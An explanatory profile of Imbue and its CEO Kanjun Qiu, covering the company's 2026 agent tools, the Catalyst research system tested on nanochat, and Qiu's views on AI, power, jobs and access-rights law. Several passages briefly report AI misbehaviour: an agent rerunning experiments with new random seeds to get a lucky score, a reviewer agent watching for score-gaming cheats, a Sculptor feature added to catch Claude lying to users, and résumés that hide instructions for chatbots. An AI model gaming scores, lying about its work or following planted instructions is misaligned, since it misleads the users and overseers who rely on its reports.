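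Albrecht's account is unusually candid for a company blog, but it is also a speech to employees that ends with a job advertisement. It doesn't mention revenue or how the staff reacted, and Albrecht speaks for Qiu throughout. He listed user interviews among the startup habits that had distracted the company, but in Imbue's other history of the period, the engineer behind Blackberry thought the team's biggest mistake was failing to ask other people about it. Small teams that build whatever excites them could easily repeat that mistake.

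### The tools of 2026

The change soon showed in what Imbue released. Between late February and the end of April, it announced at least five tools besides Sculptor:

- Latchkey handles the passwords and keys that agents need to use online services. AI Engineer's *Imbue*, a conference organizer's profile of the company, describes it as a credential layer for agents on the user's own computer.
- Vet uses a language model to review code and find mistakes that ordinary tests miss.
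- mngr starts and tracks many coding agents at once, on one computer or on rented machines.
- Bouncer, which Imbue announced with the slogan "Heal your feed", is for social media. Qiu had written the year before that she would like a Twitter feed built around thoughtful topics and friends.
- Blueprint helps plan larger coding tasks before an agent starts on them.

Most of these are tools for programmers, and several address problems that Imbue's own engineers had with agents. mngr has grown the most. Imbue's page on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, lists 54 projects, and well over half are mngr or its plugins. Some plugins connect it to cloud providers such as Amazon and Google, and others to outside companies' coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The number of projects shows how much the teams release, but not how many people use the software.

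### Catalyst

Imbue still does research, but now tends to release it as software too. In July 2026 it released Catalyst, a tool that uses AI agents to run computational experiments. Imbue's *Automating AI model research with evolution* (2026) tests Catalyst on a task that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy devised. An agent receives a program that trains a small language model, nanochat, for exactly five minutes on one H100 chip. The agent can change the model's design and training method to make it predict unfamiliar text as well as possible.

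The score is in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p(token)

B is the length of the text in bytes, and p(token) is the probability the model gave each token when predicting it. A model that gives the text a higher probability gets a lower, better score. A byte is 8 bits, so a model with a score of 1 could in principle compress the text to an eighth of its size.

A single agent working on this task tends to get stuck. In one of Imbue's runs, an agent concluded that it had exhausted every promising idea, then kept repeating the same setup with different random starting numbers to try to get a lucky result. Imbue also found that models misread their own experiments. Some concluded that a graph confirmed their hypothesis when a human could see that it did not, or could see that the experiment was faulty.

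Catalyst tries to prevent this by maintaining several interpretations of the evidence at once. Each "interpretation strand" contains one account of what the experiments so far mean and a plan for what to try next. In most rounds, Catalyst picks some strands, favoring those with high scores, and has a separate agent propose one experiment for each. It runs the most promising proposals and uses the results to update the accounts in the chosen strands and a few others.

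In every tenth round of the nanochat test, some strands combined what they had learned into a theory. Some of these also split, with an agent writing a rival theory and a bolder plan. Catalyst then had each new or updated strand produce its best training program and scored the strand on how well the program worked, on the assumption that a better understanding leads to a better program. It also gave higher scores to strands whose plans differed from the others. A reviewing agent looked for cheating, such as a program that improves the score without improving the model.

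By default, Catalyst shows each experiment's result to three extra strands. This is a compromise. Experiments are expensive, so sharing a result with only a few strands seems wasteful, but sharing a flawed one with all of them could mislead the whole population.

After 340 experiments, Catalyst had reached 0.9361 bits per byte and was still improving when Imbue stopped it. Imbue says that Catalyst improved the model three times as much as an ordinary agent did, based on the average of three attempts reported by the company Weco AI. Imbue also compared Catalyst with a published result from the company Recursive Superintelligence, which Catalyst beat, and with a run of Catalyst using only one strand, which did clearly worse.

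The single-strand run is the most informative because it used the same AI model, hardware and prompts, so the difference probably comes from the competing interpretations. For the comparison with Recursive, Imbue counted only the earlier part of Recursive's run, because Recursive switched to a faster chip partway through. Imbue also had to guess how many experiments Recursive had done, and it acknowledges that Recursive's system may be more efficient. Imbue warns users to verify results and not to "expect miracles just yet".

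Imbue reports only one full run of Catalyst, and another might have gone better or worse. The agents also chose their changes by repeatedly testing on the same text, so part of the gain may not carry over to new text. Nanochat is tiny, so its best training settings may not suit a large model.

Catalyst is open source, under a license that requires anyone who distributes a modified version, or runs one as an online service, to share the code. But the agents in the test ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. Sculptor also requires a Claude subscription by default, though an experimental setting lets users choose other models, including open ones. Users can inspect and change Imbue's part of the system, but Anthropic decides what Claude can do, what it costs and who may use it. Albrecht said at Sculptor's launch that he eventually wanted everything to be open, including "the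 underlying language model". Since Imbue has stepped back from training large models, that goal depends on other developers continuing to release good open ones.

The bitter lesson could also apply to Catalyst, which compensates for current models' tendency to stick with a conclusion, much as Crafty compensated for the weaknesses of GPT-4. A future model that revises its conclusions more readily might need Catalyst much less.

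### Qiu's position in 2026

Qiu is still chief executive of Imbue, and Albrecht is its chief technology officer. The company's mid-2026 team page, *We build tools that put software under your control*, lists about 30 people, with nearly 20 in engineering and only one in research. Qiu now has a chief of staff, Cathy Zhao. The page also lists Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and the writer and scientist Michael Nielsen among the company's advisers and investors. Imbue offers free space in its San Francisco office to small teams building what it calls "honest or punk software".

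AI Engineer still listed both founders in the same roles in late August. As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public announcement of a change in those roles, a new funding round or a sale of the company.

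## What does Qiu argue about AI and power, and what other public roles does she have?

Qiu's central public argument is that AI shifts power from the people who use software to the people who build and own it. She made this argument most fully in an essay from May 2025, when Imbue was still testing Sculptor, and has repeated it since in interviews and at Imbue's events.

### From automation to ownership

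Qiu writes that Imbue's founders first expected agents that automate computer tasks to distribute power naturally. They changed their minds when they thought about who would decide how those agents behaved.

Qiu argues that AI makes software much more powerful, and that by default this power goes to whoever can build and own the software, since they decide what it does. A company that owns an agent could use it to serve its own interests by nudging people toward advertisers' products, gathering valuable private data, or playing on users' emotions to keep them engaged. Qiu thinks social media already works this way. In the Decoder interview that Imbue reproduces, she called the social media feed the first AI agent, because it makes decisions for people who can barely influence it.

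Her remedy is for people to create, change and control their own agents. For example, she would like an agent that helps her follow local ballot measures, and an app that protects her grandmother from scam calls in Chinese. She also expects that platforms will have to treat their users better if those users can switch to tools of their own. But she doesn't think tools are enough, so she also wants laws that let people get their data out of companies' systems and that protect them from other people's agents.

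Qiu's argument is weakest where it moves from company ownership to exploitation. On Imbue's podcast, in *From lawless spaces to true liberty*, she calls the spreadsheet "one of the most deeply empowering things that exist", because people can see the whole system as they build it. Yet Excel, the best-known spreadsheet program, is a closed Microsoft product. A feed differs from Excel mainly because the company keeps deciding what each person sees, and earns more when people stay longer than they meant to. A company's agent could resemble either, depending on how the company makes money. Qiu's remark on Decoder that "people are not bad, incentives are bad" supports this narrower and more convincing version of her argument.

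### Trust and the personal computer

Qiu says users have trouble with general agents because delegating is hard, even for a founder with human employees. Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Qiu for Masters of Scale, wanted an app to combine data from her wearable sensors with her health records. She asked whether she could simply tell an Imbue agent to make it, and Qiu said that this "would be awesome and magical, but would not work".

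Qiu suggested building the app one feature at a time, starting with the data from a sensor ring and then adding the health records. Users can test each piece before adding the next, so they never have to trust the agent with the whole job. Qiu said autonomy was not the goal and she wanted software to feel like clay in the user's hands. Imbue's *Reinventing AI agents* (2024) quotes a similar definition of "empower" from her, in which people feel that they know how to customize a tool to their needs.

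Even a reliable agent may serve someone else's interests. To address both problems, Qiu argues that people affected by software should be able to find out how it makes decisions and change them. On Decoder, host Hayden Field asked her about job applicants who hide instructions to chatbots in their résumés. Qiu, who had seen people try to game such systems while at Sourceress, said applicants do this when an algorithm makes the decision and they cannot appeal. She also objected to automated video interviews, which save time for employers but not for applicants.

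Qiu proposed giving applicants their own AI tools. That could easily make things worse, because employers who receive far more automated applications will probably screen them more aggressively. Qiu herself called the contest a "war of attrition" and also proposed helping people learn new skills.

Qiu often compares AI today with the early history of the personal computer. In the 1960s, she says, people expected to share large central computers through terminals. Then researchers at Xerox PARC, the copier company's laboratory in Palo Alto, developed the windows, files and folders that let ordinary people use a computer of their own. Qiu thinks AI is still at the central-computer stage and needs similar inventions. She also credits PARC with the mouse, which Douglas Engelbart's group at the Stanford Research Institute had invented earlier.

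The comparison is useful for explaining why interfaces matter but less useful for understanding power, because a personal computer runs on its owner's desk, while the strongest AI models run in their developers' data centers. Most of Imbue's tools depend on such models. Models that anyone can download, like the one DeepSeek released shortly before the interview, reduce that dependence.

The openness of the personal computer and the early internet also didn't last. Qiu told Field that over the past ten years the internet had turned into a set of walled gardens, closed systems that users find hard to leave. Without rules to protect them, better tools would therefore probably not keep power distributed for long. On the podcast, Qiu suggested that muskets helped bring about democracy because they made large numbers of ordinary people more useful in war than a few armored knights. Matt Boulos,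 a lawyer and computer scientist who leads Imbue's policy work, replied that technology creates temptations, but laws still have to define what is acceptable.

### Jobs and AI takeover

On the same podcast, Qiu sorted the dangers of AI into four groups according to how each one works:

- AI gives more power to actors who would do harm.
- It moves power from labor to capital, meaning from people who work for wages to those who own the machines.
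- It makes automated systems harder to resist. People could once disobey an unjust law and get it changed, but it is hard to argue with an algorithm.
- It causes what Boulos calls "psychic damage", the helplessness people feel when they can't change their circumstances.

Qiu's worry about jobs goes beyond lost wages. She argues that governments treat people well partly because they depend on their taxes, and points to Russia and the United Arab Emirates as states that can rely on oil and gas instead. If machines produce most of the wealth, citizens everywhere could lose that influence. She also worries about psychic damage, including a sense of helplessness, and cites the economist Lisa Kahn, who found that people who graduate from college in a recession earn less for years afterward. Kahn's study measured wages, so the helplessness is Qiu's own inference.

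Qiu did not expect AI to take every job within ten years but thought it could within fifty. Boulos was more skeptical. He said a company buying fabric for baseball caps needs someone to judge whether the supplier seems trustworthy and to take responsibility if the choice is wrong. He expected high unemployment with winners and losers, and thought this would require different policies from a world where nobody works.

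Qiu's short-term answer is "bottom-up automation", in which workers automate parts of their own jobs and become more valuable. A software company can encourage this by designing for the people who use its product rather than the manager who buys it. However, an employer could still keep the automation and dismiss the worker who built it. Qiu thinks that in the long run everyone will have to own something that produces income, much as a small-business owner does. She said she was not sure how to achieve this.

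She puts AI takeover in the first group, with terrorism and authoritarian governments, because in each case a dangerous actor gains power. Society can keep power away from such actors, for example through safety research or by making AI companies check who their customers are. It can also make itself harder to hurt, for example with a drug that works against all viruses. Qiu takes the risk of AI takeover seriously but says people already discuss it often. The episode listing for Wright (2025), *Human Agency vs "Agentic" AI*, includes a section titled "Kanjun: Takeoff has already begun", which suggests she thought a period of very rapid AI progress was under way.

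Qiu worries more about AI systems that do exactly what their owners want, at everyone else's expense, than about systems that escape human control and pursue aims nobody chose. Boulos went further on the podcast and said the AI safety community had done "a great disservice" by concentrating on runaway systems, which he considered very improbable. Qiu did not say that she agreed.

The two problems are harder to separate than Boulos suggests. Owning an agent removes a company's conflicting interests, but it doesn't ensure the agent does what its owner wants. Imbue has had to deal with this problem itself, and added a feature to Sculptor partly to catch Claude lying to its users. Qiu's plan for user-owned agents depends on progress in safety research, which she mentions only briefly.

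### Access rights and the Agentic Futures Initiative

An agent is of little use if websites block it. Qiu complained to el Kaliouby that LinkedIn would block her for using an agent on her own profile, even though the contacts were hers. She and Boulos want a law requiring interoperability, so that people can take their data out of a service and use it with software they choose. She said Congress had rejected one such proposal, and she hoped to support something similar in California.

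Boulos (2025) makes the legal case in *Digital Freedom Depends on Access Rights*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. Over the twentieth century, courts and lawmakers protected Americans' privacy from the government and, less fully, from one another. Much of life has since moved into digital spaces where private companies set the rules. Those companies can use their terms of service to keep out agents that might help their customers. Boulos's examples include Amazon, which blocks ChatGPT, and Salesforce, which stopped the search company Glean from using data in the workplace chat program Slack.

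Boulos argues that existing law can't fix this. Antitrust law deals with abuses of monopoly, whereas blocking outside software is common across the industry. Discrimination law protects particular groups, but these restrictions apply to everyone. He therefore proposes a right for people to access their own data and the systems they depend on. Platforms would not be allowed to turn people away because of the tools they use.

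He presents the ACCESS Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, as a step in this direction. It would require large platforms to provide interfaces that let outside agents check what personal data the platform holds about someone and potentially remove it. Boulos notes that its sponsors first drafted it after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

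That scandal also shows a risk of access rights. Cambridge Analytica's data came from an outside app that collected information about the people who installed it and about their Facebook friends, who had not consented. A LinkedIn network or a Twitter feed is also mostly information about other people. Qiu's argument that "it's our data" is strong for a person's own health records but much weaker for information about their contacts, and a good access law would have to treat the two differently.

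Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) raise another difficulty in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, where they call it naive to treat agents as ordinary users. An agent is an intermediary that may lack information or act against the interests of the person it represents, and millions of agents could make such mistakes at once. On the podcast, by contrast, Boulos compared an agent to a friend sent out for bananas, whom no supermarket would turn away.

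In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) suggests that a service verify who runs an agent and whether its user has permitted the specific action. The service would also set its own limits, such as a spending cap or a request for fresh confirmation, in case someone has hijacked the agent. It would then send the user a receipt so that they can challenge what the agent did.

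These checks are compatible with most of what Boulos wants, but they would let a service turn away software that can't identify itself. Lawmakers would have to allow this without letting platforms use security as an excuse to shut out competitors, and Boulos's article doesn't explain how.

Imbue also pursues its policy aims through the Agentic Futures Initiative (AFI). *A Healthy Ecosystem for AI Agents* (Boulos, 2025) lists the founding members as Imbue, Anthropic, Intuit, Edgerunner AI, Unstructured, Shift5 and Lilt AI. Imbue announced its membership on November 7, 2025, about a week after the launch. *AI agents are getting a lobby group in DC* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that the lobbying firm Aquia Group organized the initiative to educate lawmakers about agents. Ryan Dattilo, a partner at the firm, had already appeared with Boulos that May on a panel about agent interoperability, *Unlocking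 Economic Potential*.

The AFI's stated aims are broad: it wants agents to work across platforms and to be secure and private. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of comments sent to the US standards agency NIST, includes a more specific AFI proposal. Companies in different industries would share information about agent security through the centers they already use to warn one another about cyberattacks. That plan is useful but far less ambitious than a legal right of access.

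The membership may help explain the caution. Anthropic would benefit if platforms had to admit agents, but it also owns the kind of powerful closed model Qiu worries about. Intuit holds its customers' tax and accounting records, and a strong right of access could force it to open its systems to competitors' agents. The members can easily agree that agents should work across platforms but have less reason to agree on who should own the agents.

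### Misuse and people who don't want to build software

If everyone can create and control powerful agents, swindlers can too. Qiu recognizes part of this problem. She expects other people's agents to make constant spam calls and manipulate shoppers, and proposes that people build filter agents to block them. But attackers can use the same tools to get around the filters, and they need only one attempt in thousands to succeed. Company-run agents have an advantage here because the company can refuse dangerous requests and ban customers. The more control users have over their agents, the fewer of these checks remain. Her proposals for protecting society from bad actors could help, but some, such as checking customers' identities, are hard to apply to software that anyone can copy and change.

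On the podcast, Qiu raised another objection she often hears: "Who cares? I don't want to modify my software." She replied that the ability to modify software is only a means to an end, and that the main point is that "software should not control me, ever". Boulos added that people may not ask for changes because they have never had much choice.

She had already conceded to el Kaliouby that many people would probably just use software made by others, "and that's okay". This makes her proposal more realistic, because a doctor who hates her clinic's record system doesn't have to rebuild it if a colleague has already shared a better version. On Decoder, Qiu described a plan called Common Source to support this kind of sharing. Developers would let customers see and change a program's code but could still charge for it, unlike the many volunteers who write open-source software. She said the plan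 would need new payment systems and policies.

Most people would then still have to trust someone else's software. They would be better off if they could inspect it, or have someone they trust do so, and easily switch to another version. Switching is hardest on social networks and marketplaces, where people stay because the other users are there. Qiu acknowledges that cheap software alone won't solve this, which makes the access law more important to her plan than the coding tools.

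### Investing, metascience and events

Qiu is also a general partner at Outset Capital, with Albrecht and Ali Rohde. Podchaser, a podcast directory, describes Outset as an angel fund and says she invests in pre-seed companies, which are usually raising their first outside money. She has also been a scout for the venture firm Sequoia Capital. Scouts find very young startups and invest the firm's money in them.

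Qiu wrote the 2022 essay *A Vision of Metascience* with Michael Nielsen, one of Imbue's advisers and investors. Metascience is the study of how science works and how to improve it. Nielsen and Qiu argue that science could choose projects and people in much better ways, but that its institutions are slow to adopt them. They want outsiders to be able to test new methods, and the best of these to spread even if established institutions resist. One such method would be to fund the proposals that reviewers disagree about most, instead of those with the highest average score.

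Her recent talks have been mostly about AI. Imbue lists appearances at the 2024 Progress Conference, on the New York Stock Exchange's video channel and at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting. The company relaunched its research podcast with a wider focus on politics and society, and in early 2026 it began a series of public events called The Art of Being Human.

Qiu opened the second event by saying that Imbue wanted an open agent ecosystem to combat monopoly power in technology, according to a transcript Imbue published in April. She said she didn't like keeping her phone in her bedroom, because she might scroll through Instagram until two in the morning, and she blamed companies that hijack people's attention for profit.

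The guest, the philosopher Adam Robbert, saw distraction as a much older problem. He said medieval monks complained that the decorated letters in their manuscripts distracted them from the text, and Socrates feared that writing would weaken people's memories. Robbert recommended training one's attention through practices like contemplation. His examples suggest that people would still struggle with distraction even if they owned all their software. They don't refute Qiu's complaint, though, because manuscripts didn't adapt to hold each reader's attention.
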